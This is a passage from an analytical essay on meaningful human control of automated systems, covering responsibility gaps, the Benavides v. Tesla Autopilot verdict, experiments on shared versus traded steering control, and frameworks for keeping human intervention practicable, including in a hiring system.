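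In the first row, both the driver and the designers of the steering can be fully responsible, because one person's moral blame does not have to reduce another's. If a mechanic carelessly leaves a wheel loose and the driver ignores the rattling, each may deserve as much blame as if the other had been careful. So neither the driver nor the manufacturer can clear themselves by showing that the other was at fault.

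Knowing about the discouragement usually makes the driver more responsible, because she can then do something about it. This holds only if she has a reasonable way to act on what she knows. The case manager may know exactly how her targets influence her, but this adds little to her blame if her only alternative is to risk dismissal. Knowledge also makes the designers more responsible. A team that had no reason to expect the wheel to deter drivers might have an excuse for the first model, but not after seeing figures that show owners have stopped intervening.

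The designers might reply that an informed driver accepted the risk. This has some force only if she is the only person hurt, because she cannot accept a risk on behalf of a cyclist the car hits.

### Four responsibility gaps

Even if blame can usually be assigned, other kinds of responsibility may be missing. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people use the term "responsibility gap" for at least four connected problems:

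- a culpability gap, where nobody deserves blame for a harm;
- a moral accountability gap, where people cannot understand or explain to one another what they did through a system;
- a public accountability gap, where citizens cannot get an adequate explanation of a public decision;
- an active responsibility gap, where the people who build or use a system are not sufficiently aware of their duty to prevent harm, or not able or motivated to fulfil it.

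A design that discourages intervention most directly creates an active responsibility gap, because it weakens the motivation of the person who is supposed to intervene. This gap exists before anyone is hurt, and it can also arise when a carmaker understands the automation's limits but its drivers do not. A moral accountability gap may follow. A driver who has never noticed her habit of not steering may be unable to explain why she didn't steer, except by saying that she seldom does.

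Discouraging intervention in a public office can also create a public accountability gap. The Polish job counsellor who ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person recorded a false reason for that person's profile. Anyone who later asked the job centre to explain the profile would have received a reason that did not match what the counsellor thought.

Discouragement is less likely to open a culpability gap than any other responsibility gap. Nobody is to blame only if the driver has a good excuse and nobody at the manufacturer could have foreseen the effect of the wheel. This is possible with a new design, but hard to believe once the company has data from many cars. Beckers and colleagues describe their finding as a culpability gap, but the problem in their study was that so much of the blame went to the driver, which is closer to what Elish describes.

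### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further and argue that responsibility gaps do not exist. They define a gap as a case in which an artificial agent has done something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed for it. They think philosophers who believe in these gaps have overlooked two possibilities. Sometimes everyone involved has a good excuse, in which case the harm was an accident and blame is not fitting. In other cases someone is to blame indirectly for an earlier choice, as Dan is.

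Veluwenkamp and Hindriks apply similar reasoning to organisations. Ten engineers might each make a steering wheel slightly stiffer for a sensible reason. None of them does anything seriously wrong, but together they produce a wheel that drivers are reluctant to turn. Some philosophers see a responsibility gap in such cases, but Veluwenkamp and Hindriks assume for most of their argument that companies can respond to moral reasons and can therefore be blameworthy themselves.

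In their view, the real problem is a control gap, a mismatch between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it ought to have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A car with lane centring has causal control over how closely it passes a cyclist but no moral control. The driver's supervision is supposed to make up for this, so a steering wheel that discourages her from correcting the car widens the gap.

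Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose a "duty of moral control", which requires people to close control gaps until the remaining risk is morally acceptable. It is a second-order duty, like the designer's duty to the pilot. They suggest it can be fulfilled by giving artificial agents moral agency, providing meaningful human control, safety engineering or social control. In the case of the resisting wheel, reducing the resistance would help to restore human control, while software that left cyclists more room would be safety engineering. A regulator that banned such wheels would presumably be exercising social control. The duty seems to fall mainly on the people they call "enablers", such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, rather than on the driver.

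The best reply is that their argument works only against their own definition of a responsibility gap, and they acknowledge that there are other useful ones. The term can instead mean that a system has caused harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. This definition is coherent because it does not assume that blame is fitting, and it identifies cases that matter. Suppose that cars kill 50 cyclists a year, to take an invented figure, because the drivers were discouraged from intervening. Unlike with lightning deaths, a company profits from selling the cars that expose cyclists to this risk. The cyclists' families could reasonably object if everyone treated each death as an accident for which nobody had to answer.

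Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could respond that a company which can predict 50 deaths is indirectly to blame for them. This seems right, so the reply shows that responsibility gaps are possible without showing that discouraging designs often create them. The concept of a control gap is more useful for preventing harm, because engineers can look for control gaps before anyone has been hurt. But once a car has hit a cyclist, closing the control gap in next year's model doesn't settle who owes the cyclist an apology or compensation. The active responsibility gap, which also concerns preventing harm, is close to the control gap in practice.

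### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025, a jury in Miami decided who should pay for a fatal crash involving Autopilot. The facts here come from a pretrial ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. He had used the accelerator to take the car to 62 miles per hour, although its cruise control was limited to 45 on that road. He dropped his phone and reached down for it.

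The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it neither sounded a warning about them nor braked. It crossed the junction and hit the Tahoe, pushing it into two people. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

McGee accepted much of the blame, testifying that he had known it was his job to watch for stop signs and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. But he said he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. In three months of owning the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot switched off because he was inattentive. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access.

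McGee was looking for his phone and did not try to steer, so the resistance in the steering wheel was not the issue in this case. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and had done too little to keep them attentive, so that drivers relied on it too much. This resembles discouragement because drivers can come to see watching the road as pointless. The strikeouts also show friction in the wrong place, since a driver who kept looking away could get Autopilot back in moments.

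Tesla argued that McGee's negligence was the sole legal cause of the crash. Judge Beth Bloom refused to decide the case on that basis, because Florida law allows an injury to have several legal causes. McGee's admission that he had failed to drive safely did not necessarily mean that "he alone is responsible". Her ruling established only that a jury could reasonably find against Tesla.

The jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the jury set compensation at about 129 million dollars, with Tesla's share about 43 million. The jury also awarded 200 million dollars in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, against Tesla alone. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant.

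Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it (Jenkins, *US judge upholds $243 million verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, or just under $130 million. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

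The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. In July the Chamber also asked the court to throw out the verdict. It objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt non-standard safety features. In September, Tesla settled another case, over an Autopilot crash involving a fire truck, shortly before a jury could decide it, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* (2026).

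### Legal and moral responsibility

The court uses the jury's percentages to divide a sum of money, so they have to add up to 100. They don't measure moral blame, since the driver and the designers can both be fully to blame. The payout from a given split also depends on who is suing, even if Tesla's conduct is the same. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that if a driver had sued over his own injuries and the jury had divided the fault in the same way, he would have received nothing in most American states.

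A manufacturer can also be legally liable for a defective product without being morally at fault. Judge Bloom's order describes two tests that Florida courts use to identify a defective design. One is whether the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The other is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and whether not using it made the product unreasonably dangerous.

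The second test could apply quite directly to a steering wheel that discourages drivers from intervening. NHTSA found that other manufacturers' lane centring resumed by itself after the driver steered, which suggests that an alternative was available. A plaintiff would still have to show that the alternative was reasonable and would have reduced the risk. The law does not require manufacturers to make products that can never injure anyone, and a design that discourages some drivers from intervening may still be reasonably safe overall.

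It is harder to show that the design caused a particular crash. One of the plaintiffs' experts in the Benavides case conceded that it would be speculative to say whether McGee would have used his phone without Autopilot. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Florida law requires evidence that the defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the injury.

The invented experiment with 200 drivers shows a limit of this standard. Of the 80 drivers who failed to steer in time with the resisting wheel, 55 steered in time with the yielding one. If one of the 80 had hit a real cyclist, there would be about a 69 per cent chance that she would have avoided him with the yielding wheel. If only 35 of the 80 had steered in time with the yielding wheel, that chance would be 44 per cent, and no injured cyclist could show from these figures alone that the yielding wheel would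 probably have prevented the collision. The resisting wheel would still account for 35 of every 80 failures, and designers who knew this would be to blame for keeping it.

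## How shared control divides steering between person and machine

A plaintiff who blames a crash on a resisting steering wheel has to point to a reasonable alternative design, and testing whether a design discourages drivers from taking control also requires an alternative to compare it with. One candidate is shared control, in which the driver and the automation turn the wheel together. The driver can correct the car without switching the automation off, but she has to push against a motor, so whether the design discourages her depends largely on how hard the motor pushes.

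In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank distinguished sharing control from trading it, as de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink recount in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (2022). In shared control, a person and a machine work on the same task at the same time, while in traded control they take turns with full authority over it. A driver can share the steering with her car while trading control of the speed with adaptive cruise control, which handles it until she brakes. Automatic emergency braking is also traded control, although the machine takes over from the driver. A lane-departure warning is neither, because it leaves all of the steering to her.

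### How the wheel pushes back

In haptic shared control, the driver and a motor both apply force to the steering wheel. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, add that the wheel's position must remain the direct input to the car. The front wheels therefore follow whatever angle the two forces produce between them. A typical controller works like this:

1. It calculates a reference angle, the steering-wheel angle that would bring the car back to its planned path. A common method picks a point on the path a few metres ahead and finds the angle that leads there.
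2. It compares the reference angle with the wheel's actual angle.
3. The motor applies a torque, or twisting force, that pulls the wheel towards the reference angle.
4. The driver feels this torque in her hands. She can let the wheel turn, hold it still or push it the other way.
5. The car moves, the controller calculates a new reference angle, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

In the simplest version, the torque is proportional to the difference between the angles:

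torque = stiffness × (reference angle − actual angle)

The motor acts like a spring that pulls the wheel toward a moving home position. Stiffness is the torque, in newton-metres, that the motor applies for each radian (about 57 degrees) between the wheel and that position.

Suppose a driver on a straight road has moved slightly left of the automation's planned path to give a cyclist more room, and is now holding the wheel straight. Because the car is left of that path, the reference angle is 10 degrees (0.1745 radians) to the right. The stiffness values in this example come from *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, 2020), which used 5.96 newton-metres per radian for weak guidance and 18.46 for strong. The other numbers are illustrative.

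With weak guidance, the motor applies 5.96 × 0.1745 = 1.04 newton-metres. If the driver grips the wheel 20 centimetres from its centre, she has to resist a force of 1.04 ÷ 0.2 = 5.2 newtons, about the weight of half a kilogram. With strong guidance, the force is 16 newtons, about the weight of 1.6 kilograms.

| Difference from the reference angle | Force at the rim, weak guidance | Force at the rim, strong guidance |
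|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees | 1.0 newtons | 3.2 newtons |
| 10 degrees | 5.2 newtons | 16 newtons |
| 30 degrees | 16 newtons | 48 newtons |

An adult driver can manage any of these forces, but she has to keep pushing for as long as she keeps the car off the automation's path, even when the wheel is straight. When she relaxes, the motor steers the car back without her having to switch the automation on again.

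Some controllers also push harder the longer the difference lasts. In Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues' *Who's the Boss?* (2020), the motor command had a second term that added up the difference over time. With the settings they used for haptic control, a constant difference would double the command after half a second and triple it after one second. Without a correction, a driver who held her line past a long row of cyclists would feel the wheel getting heavier as she went. To reduce such conflicts, their controller also took the driver's actual steering into account when it planned the path, and it replanned every 0.3 seconds.

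### What stiffness does to small corrections

Abbink and colleagues call the strength of the guidance its "level of haptic authority". The driver steers manually if the guidance has no stiffness, and the car is in effect fully automated if the guidance is so stiff that she cannot turn the wheel against the motor. They quote earlier work by Griffiths and Gillespie, who found it difficult to choose a level in between because a driver may struggle to overpower guidance that is too stiff, while very weak guidance lets the car stray too far from its path. In 2011, most designers still seemed to choose the level by trial and error.

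The stiffness of the guidance determines how much effort a driver needs to depart from the machine's path, and if the guidance acts like a spring, this effort grows with the size of the correction. This helps meaningful human control because many good reasons to steer, such as giving a cyclist slightly more room, call for only a small correction. With weak guidance, a small correction takes very little effort, so these reasons can still affect what the car does. If lane centring instead switches off whenever the driver steers, restoring it is as much trouble after a slight correction as after a large one, and she is most likely to give up the slight ones.

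However, the spring's resistance does not depend on why the driver steers. It resists a swerve around a motorcyclist the machine has not detected as much as an equally large swerve made by mistake, and tripling its stiffness triples the force against both.

### Weak and strong guidance in an emergency

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off in an experiment on emergency steering. Forty-eight people, in three groups of 16, drove a simulator at a fixed 60 kilometres an hour. Occasionally a pedestrian, a deer or another vehicle entered the lane and stopped about one second ahead, and the automation swerved around it. One group had weak guidance and another had strong guidance. For the third group, the simulator ignored the driver's steering during the swerve, although the driver could still feel the motor through the wheel.

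The researchers told everyone that the automation would always help, and for the first eight obstacles it did. But in the last trial, it did nothing about an obstacle for half of each group, and for the other half it swerved into oncoming traffic although the lane was clear.

| Collisions | Automation swerves correctly | Automation does nothing | Automation swerves into traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
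| Driver's steering ignored | 0 of 128 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Strong guidance | 6 of 128 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Weak guidance | 29 of 128 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

When the automation was right to swerve, drivers with weak guidance crashed almost five times as often as those with strong guidance, because their own steering interfered more with the swerve. But they were much better at stopping the automation when it swerved into traffic. Both differences were statistically significant.

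In the trial where the automation was inactive, the differences between groups were not significant. The automation's stiffness cannot have made the wheel harder to turn in that trial, so if drivers used to strong guidance really do worse in this situation, it is probably because they learned over eight successful swerves to leave the steering to the car. Finding out whether they do worse would take far more than eight drivers per group.

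Joost de Winter, who co-wrote *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, uses these results to argue against keeping the driver in the loop. He supposes that the automation steers correctly in 990 of 1,000 emergencies and into traffic in the other 10. The collision rates then imply 10 crashes if the car ignores the driver's steering, 55 with strong guidance and 228 with weak guidance.

This calculation counts false swerves as a share of emergencies, but in the experiment the false swerve happened on a clear road, and cars spend far more time on clear roads than in emergencies. The number of false swerves for every real emergency is therefore a more useful measure. At the experiment's collision rates, weak guidance causes fewer crashes than strong guidance only if the system makes more than about 36 false swerves for every 100 real emergencies. A good system should make far fewer,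 so strong guidance, or ignoring the driver's input entirely, may well be right for emergency steering.

That conclusion does not carry over to ordinary lane centring, because lane centring in a Level 2 car runs for hours and relies on the driver to correct it, often with several seconds to spare. An emergency system acts for a second or two when a person is too slow to help.

### Handing over all authority

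A designer can avoid the continuous push by having the driver and the automation trade control instead of sharing it. In the traded mode of the Delft simulator study, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, the automation gave up all control as soon as the driver applied more than 0.2 newton-metres of torque. On a steering wheel with a radius of 20 centimetres, that takes a force of one newton at the rim, about the weight of 100 grams. The automation's torque gradually returned once the driver's torque had stayed below the threshold for more than one second.

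With this system, the driver passing the cyclist crosses the threshold with a light push and then steers without resistance. But if she relaxes her hands while still beside him, after a second the motor begins to steer the car back towards the centre of the lane, and she has to push again. Haptic control would require her to push the whole time, but she could feel where the automation would take the car. She pushes less with the threshold, but the wheel's behaviour changes abruptly and she has to keep track of whether she or the automation is steering.

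Other systems pass control between the driver and the automation with a button. In *Who's the Boss?*, Bhardwaj and colleagues compared one such system with haptic control by having 11 people drive a simulated vehicle at 36 kilometres an hour. Of the ten obstacles in each run, the driver could not see two and the automation could not detect another two. When the automation could not detect an obstacle, drivers failed to avoid 2 of 66 under haptic control and 1 of 66 with the button, so neither method was clearly safer. With the button, they swerved significantly wider around these obstacles. They also started to swerve slightly later across all kinds of obstacle, by a little under a metre, or roughly a tenth of a second.

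Sharing the task also caused errors that neither the driver nor the automation made alone. When both could detect an obstacle, neither hit it when steering alone, but together they hit 1 of 198 under haptic control and 5 of 198 with the button. There were too few collisions to rank the two methods. The drivers also knew that the automation would miss two obstacles in every run, so the experiment cannot show how they would respond to a failure after months without one.

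### The Delft experiment

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* also reports how each kind of steering felt to drivers. The 24 participants were students and researchers at the university, aged 23 to 36. They wore virtual-reality headsets and used a steering wheel to drive along a two-lane rural road, overtaking slower vehicles amid oncoming traffic. Their speed was fixed at 50 kilometres an hour.

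After one manual trial, each person drove four trials with haptic control and four with traded control, in random order. In every automated trial, the automation failed silently and the car headed towards a motorcyclist. After each trial, drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including that they had sufficient control and that the car understood their intentions.

The researchers had predicted eight differences in behaviour between the modes, and the data supported four of them.

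| Measure | Result | Same measurement in both modes? |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Shorter with haptic control | No |
| Number of takeovers | Higher with haptic control | No |
| Peak steering torque | Lower with haptic control | Yes |
| Shortest time to collision | Longer with haptic control | Yes |

The largest differences were in takeovers (1.37 standard deviations) and reaction times (1.33), the two measures that were not fully comparable between the modes. Reaction time ended under haptic control when the driver's torque and the motor's torque began to oppose each other noticeably, and under traded control when the driver took authority from the automation. Under haptic control, a driver who held the wheel still while the motor started to turn it might therefore count as having reacted before she had decided to do anything. The same signals determined the number of takeovers.

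Peak torque was 0.57 standard deviations lower with haptic control than with traded control, even though a driver using haptic control has to push against the motor throughout a correction. This may be because drivers using traded control intervened later and had to turn more sharply, but the experiment did not test this. The two designs did not differ significantly in how much the driver's and the motor's torques conflicted, how smoothly the car moved or how far it strayed from its planned path.

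The predictions about drivers' feelings did much worse. Only one of 15 held up: the more the torques conflicted in a trial, the less the driver felt that the car understood her (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). The researchers had also expected drivers who reacted quickly to feel more in control, but slower reactions were significantly associated with a stronger feeling of control (slope 0.24, p = 0.01).

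The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed real relationships, and the participants were young people at a technical university, who may not drive like everyone else. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* presents the results as preliminary evidence for an evaluation method rather than as general findings about drivers.

### Feeling in control and being in control

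A driver who reacts late to a motorcyclist has less control over what happens to him, however much control she feels she has. One explanation for the unexpected result is that drivers who feel in control become complacent and so react later. But this does not fit the comparison between modes, because drivers tended to feel more in control with haptic steering, where they reacted sooner. Another explanation is that a late reaction calls for a larger correction, which feels more like steering. Nobody has yet tested either explanation.

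The ratings of being understood are just as hard to take literally, because the automation followed a prerecorded path and did not adapt to any driver. When drivers felt that it understood them, its path and the feel of the wheel happened to suit them. A manufacturer could therefore make drivers feel understood by adjusting the steering torque, without making the car more responsive to their reasons.

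Using low conflict as a sign of good design is dangerous. The study counted conflict only when the driver and the motor applied opposing torques. A driver who has stopped correcting the car applies no torque, so this measure records no conflict. If her ratings followed the same pattern, she might feel that the car understood her best when she had the least influence over it.

Drivers' ratings of control can still help locate a problem. Drivers may complain about a sudden change in the wheel that does not appear in the recorded data. But testing whether a car tracks its driver's reasons requires giving the driver a reason to steer and checking whether the car's path changes in time.

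Drivers rated their sense of responsibility fairly high in both modes, perhaps because the researchers had told them to intervene whenever the car behaved unsafely. Their comments suggest that each mode can still weaken that feeling. One driver felt less responsible under haptic control when the wheel seemed to force her into a move, and another did under traded control because she was no longer physically engaged in steering. These are individual remarks, but they suggest that stronger guidance is not a simple remedy for a driver who has lost interest, because it leaves her fewer decisions to make even though she feels more through the wheel.

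### Owners whose lane centring stays on

These experiments lasted minutes or at most a few hours, but people use their own cars for years. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, surveyed 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, call lane centring cooperative if it stays on while the driver steers within the lane. By this definition, Ford's and Nissan's systems were cooperative, while Tesla's and General Motors' (GM's) were not.

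According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), a Tesla driver had to switch lane centring back on manually. GM's system could resume automatically, sometimes after a delay, but only once the driver had returned to the centre of the lane and stopped steering.

Owners watched videos of their own make of car driving on a motorway with the automation on. In one, the road was empty. In another, the car overtook a pickup truck and trailer that were touching the line between the lanes. In the last, the pickup weaved in and out of its lane before the car passed it. The owners then answered questions about what they would do.

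| Situation | Cooperative owners, compared with the others: would steer to one side of the lane | Would keep both hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 36% more likely | No significant difference |
| Pickup on the line | 26% more likely | 40% less likely |
| Weaving pickup | 29% more likely | 48% less likely |

Beside the weaving pickup, about 10 per cent of Tesla and GM owners would have kept both hands off the wheel, compared with about 5 per cent of Ford and Nissan owners. That is twice the share, but a difference of only about 5 percentage points. The difference in steering was larger, at about 9 points (33 per cent compared with about 42 per cent).

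Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers whose systems switch off may be less willing to intervene because "it's a pain to reactivate the system again and again". This would be the same kind of discouragement that the resisting car illustrates. But the survey also found that most owners in all four groups, including Tesla's and GM's, believed their lane centring stayed on while they steered, which makes her explanation harder to accept. People are unlikely to be avoiding a nuisance they don't think exists, unless they have learned the habit without noticing why. If they have, the influence on them is hidden, which makes their ownership of the habit more doubtful.

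The owners had chosen different cars, so they may also have differed from the start. Mueller and colleagues therefore took into account what each owner would do without the automation. Their percentages for the pickup on the line show why this matters.

| Owners who would steer to one side | Driving manually | With the automation on | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 46% | 27% | −19 |
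| GM | 50% | 33% | −17 |
| Ford | 40% | 39% | −1 |
| Nissan | 56% | 37% | −19 |

Nissan's system is cooperative, yet its owners' willingness to steer fell as much as Tesla owners' did. Ford owners were the only group whose willingness hardly changed. The comparison is rough, because people could choose to stay behind the pickup in the question about manual driving but had to assume they would overtake in the other question. Even so, some of the apparent benefit of cooperative steering may come from something else about Ford's system or the people who buy it.

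The survey asked owners what they would do and did not record their actual behaviour. It also did not consider how strongly each steering wheel resists the driver. Mueller and colleagues note that some systems stay on but resist so strongly that drivers complain of "fighting" them. Keeping lane centring on therefore saves drivers the trouble of turning it back on, but not the effort of steering against it.

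Some manufacturers make the resistance strong when the driver first turns the wheel, then reduce it quickly as she continues. This could help prevent accidental overrides, since a slight nudge meets the full resistance, while a driver who means to steer has to overcome it only briefly. It could still deter small corrections, which may end before the resistance falls. IIHS recommends in *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* that cars respond to the driver's steering even when lane centring is on, but the recommendation doesn't specify how much force she should need.

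### When to share and when to trade

*Shared control versus traded control in driving* presents its authors' disagreement about which of the two methods is better, a question they have debated in front of students for ten years. David Abbink argues for haptic control in cars whose drivers must be ready to intervene, because a driver who feels the motor's torque all the time can learn what the automation does well and notice when it goes wrong. He cites a simulator study in which the automation failed silently just before a curve. Drivers with haptic control stayed on the road, while those who had handed over the steering regained control too late.

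De Winter replies that such failures are rare and that haptic control has its own drawbacks. In one simulator study, guidance reduced drivers' average distance from the centre of a narrow road by only about a centimetre, from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres. The same drivers went faster with guidance, averaging 113 kilometres an hour rather than 106, which may have cancelled out the benefit. They did not speed up when the guidance grew weaker above a set speed. He also points out that a driver may not feel very light guidance and so may not know whether it is on. When the automation starts to change lanes while the driver means to stay in hers, the two will push against each other.

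Bastiaan Petermeijer, the third author, thinks the choice between trading and sharing control depends on the surroundings. On a simple motorway, a car may be able to ask its driver to take over well in advance, so trading control is reasonable. On more complicated roads, where failures come without warning, it is safer for the driver to be steering already. In a test-track study he describes, the car's path passed close to a parked car. Traded control switched off when drivers corrected it, while haptic control stayed on but resisted them. Both could be annoying, but drivers preferred the haptic version.

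Petermeijer grants that haptic control may keep a driver's hands busy while her mind wanders. Drivers on a test track hit an obstacle with their hands on the wheel, so this is a serious possibility. Abbink and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that there was little evidence about long-term use, and de Winter and colleagues still call for data from real driving. Nobody has shown that haptic control prevents the loss of attention or skill over months.

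Abbink thinks trading control is best once a manufacturer takes responsibility for the driving while its automation is on. As long as the driver remains responsible and must be able to intervene at any time, he thinks she should share control with the automation. This matters for meaningful human control because sharing keeps the person responsible for the steering involved in it. His view favours shared control for Level 2 cars, even if their makers say the automation seldom fails.

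The evidence points towards light guidance in ordinary driving, combined with lane centring that stays on when the driver steers, though the condition itself does not specify how stiff the wheel should be. The driver could then make small corrections with little effort and would not have to turn lane centring back on afterwards. A separate emergency system could steer much harder for a second or two, but the driver would find it harder to stop a false swerve. De Winter and colleagues suggest a combination of this kind, but warn that it needs more research on the danger of injury and on how the car should resolve conflicts between driver and automation.

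Light guidance also has a commercial drawback. If the driver lets go, the car follows its lane less accurately, so she has to keep steering. This is useful when she is supposed to supervise the system, but most people do not want to do it. In each group of owners in the IIHS survey, between 66 and 76 per cent preferred to let the system steer on its own, and fewer than one in five wanted to be involved.

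## Requirements and tests that keep intervention practicable

Most owners would rather let the car steer, so manufacturers have little commercial reason to keep them involved. How easily people can intervene may therefore depend on what engineers, employers and regulators require and how they test it.

### Four properties, applied to hiring

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues translate the tracking and tracing conditions into four properties that designers can work on. One of their examples is a hiring system. Applicants record video answers to an employer's questions, and software scores the applicants for traits such as creativity and conscientiousness, based on facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice. Its developers trained it on current employees' interviews and performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software lists the applicants who reach the next round.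 Neither the employer nor the applicants get an explanation of the scores, and applicants never see theirs.

The first property is an explicit moral operating domain. Engineers already define the roads, weather and traffic in which an automated car can work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add what a system ought to do, which can differ from what it can do, as when a hammer is used as a weapon. For the hiring system, the domain might include the employer's aim of reducing discrimination and the applicants' interest in deciding how to present themselves. Writing such aims down can expose conflicts. This employer wants a more diverse workforce, but software trained on its current staff may favour people who resemble them. Moral limits are hard to build into software, because people disagree about them and many cannot be quantified. People therefore still decide whether to depart from the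 domain, or whether to use the system at all.

Second, the people and the AI need compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities. In hiring, this mainly concerns what counts as competence. A manager may think of creativity as the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, while the software's creativity score reflects the expressions and words that were associated with good reviews in the past. She would then take a high score as evidence of problem-solving ability, which the software did not measure.

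The third property is that people's ability and authority match their responsibility. The employer has the authority to set the pass mark and choose whom to hire, but without an explanation of the scores it has little ability to recognise a mistaken rejection.

The fourth property links what the system does to people who are aware of their moral responsibility, and the link runs in both directions. For the forward link, anyone who makes a morally important decision, such as setting the pass mark, must be aware of her responsibility at the time, even though software will carry the decision out. For the backward link, an investigator looking into an applicant's complaint about a rejection should readily find the human decisions behind that outcome, including the pass mark and the choice of training data. This requires good records, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that it may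 demand more than the original tracing condition.

They believe that a system that completely lacks any one of these four properties is not under meaningful human control, but that having all four does not guarantee it. Each property is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the case.

### What the properties miss

Suppose the employer repairs its hiring system. It writes down its aims, agrees on a definition of competence with the developers, obtains an explanation for every score, trains its managers to question the scores and keeps full records. A manager may restore any applicant the software has rejected, but she has to fill in a two-page form and conduct an extra interview herself. The records show both her approvals and her overrides, but her superiors review only the overrides.

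One day she notices that the software has marked down a strong applicant because he stammers. She understands the error, has the authority to correct it and knows that she is responsible. But she has 60 other applicants to deal with, so she lets the rejection stand. The system has all four properties to a fair degree, and the backward link has made overriding more burdensome, much as the register of changed profiles did in Polish job centres.

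Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues could reply that their third property includes a "reasonable mechanism for overruling" the AI, and that this one is not reasonable. That is a natural reading, but they do not explain how to tell whether a mechanism is reasonable. It would help to add a requirement that people who recognise a good reason to intervene usually do so, even after months of using the system.

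The employer could test this by having managers rate a sample of interviews before they see the scores. Suppose the software rejects 80 applicants whom the managers rated highly, and the employer randomly assigns half to the form and half to a single click. If managers restore 5 of 40 applicants with the form and 30 of 40 with the click, the form is the main obstacle. The employer could remove another deterrent by reviewing a random sample of approvals along with the overrides, so that disagreeing with the software no longer attracts extra scrutiny.

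### Calvert's framework

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, offers a way to work out who must run such tests and act on the results. He derives nine principles from research on weapons, cars, healthcare and related ideas about control. Some restate the tracking and tracing conditions. Others include involving a broad range of stakeholders, making clear how person and machine share control, and building in redundancy so that another safeguard remains if one fails.

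His framework arranges people and organisations by their distance from the technology. The user and any remote supervisor are closest. Around them are the designers, the manufacturer, those who train users, and the surroundings in which the system operates. Government, regulators and society are furthest away. Designers then work through five steps:

1. map the parts of the system and decide which are close to its operation;
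2. list who can control it directly and how they learn from experience;
3. list who can influence it from further away and how they could change it;
4. check tracing, by following the chain of control and assessing each person's knowledge and ability;
5. check tracking, by asking whose reasons the system should respond to and whether it does.

For the hiring system, this exercise might show that nobody has the job of studying the managers' overrides and reporting the software's errors to its developers.

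Calvert also distinguishes two ways control can improve. In proximal updating, the user or the software learns from experience. In distal updating, people further away deliberately change the design, the training or the rules. He expects users to become more capable of exerting control as they gain experience. The driver who has learned from experience to leave the wheel alone is a counterexample. Distal updating could correct this, but Calvert notes that social pressure for change often needs a trigger, such as the system's performance in the world. A habit of not steering may not provide one until there is a crash.

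Redundancy has a similar weakness, because the framework allows the user to serve as a backup for the technology, and a user who is reluctant to act is a poor backup. The fourth step would therefore be more useful if designers also asked how often people in the user's position intervene when they should.

### A pause instead of a shutdown

Sometimes a person needs to interrupt a system only briefly, but the design gives her no way to do so. Trucks have brake assistants meant to prevent serious rear-end collisions. When a car joins the motorway close in front of a truck, the assistant may brake against the driver's wishes. Some drivers switch it off in these situations and occasionally forget to switch it back on. A hypothetical driver who switches it off for 30 seconds at each of ten junctions loses five minutes of protection. If he forgets to switch it back on after the last junction and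 drives for another three hours, he loses three more hours of protection.

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, proposes a button that pauses an assistant for a set time, after which it switches itself back on and signals that it has done so. Herrmann uses the term "intervenability" for designs that systematically support such temporary changes. An intervention applies for a limited time or to a single case, and the system keeps running in the background. An emergency stop, by contrast, may lead to a long and awkward restart, so people tend to avoid it and let the process continue. Reconfiguration, unlike an intervention, changes the system permanently.

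Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels according to how much planning they require.

| Level | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
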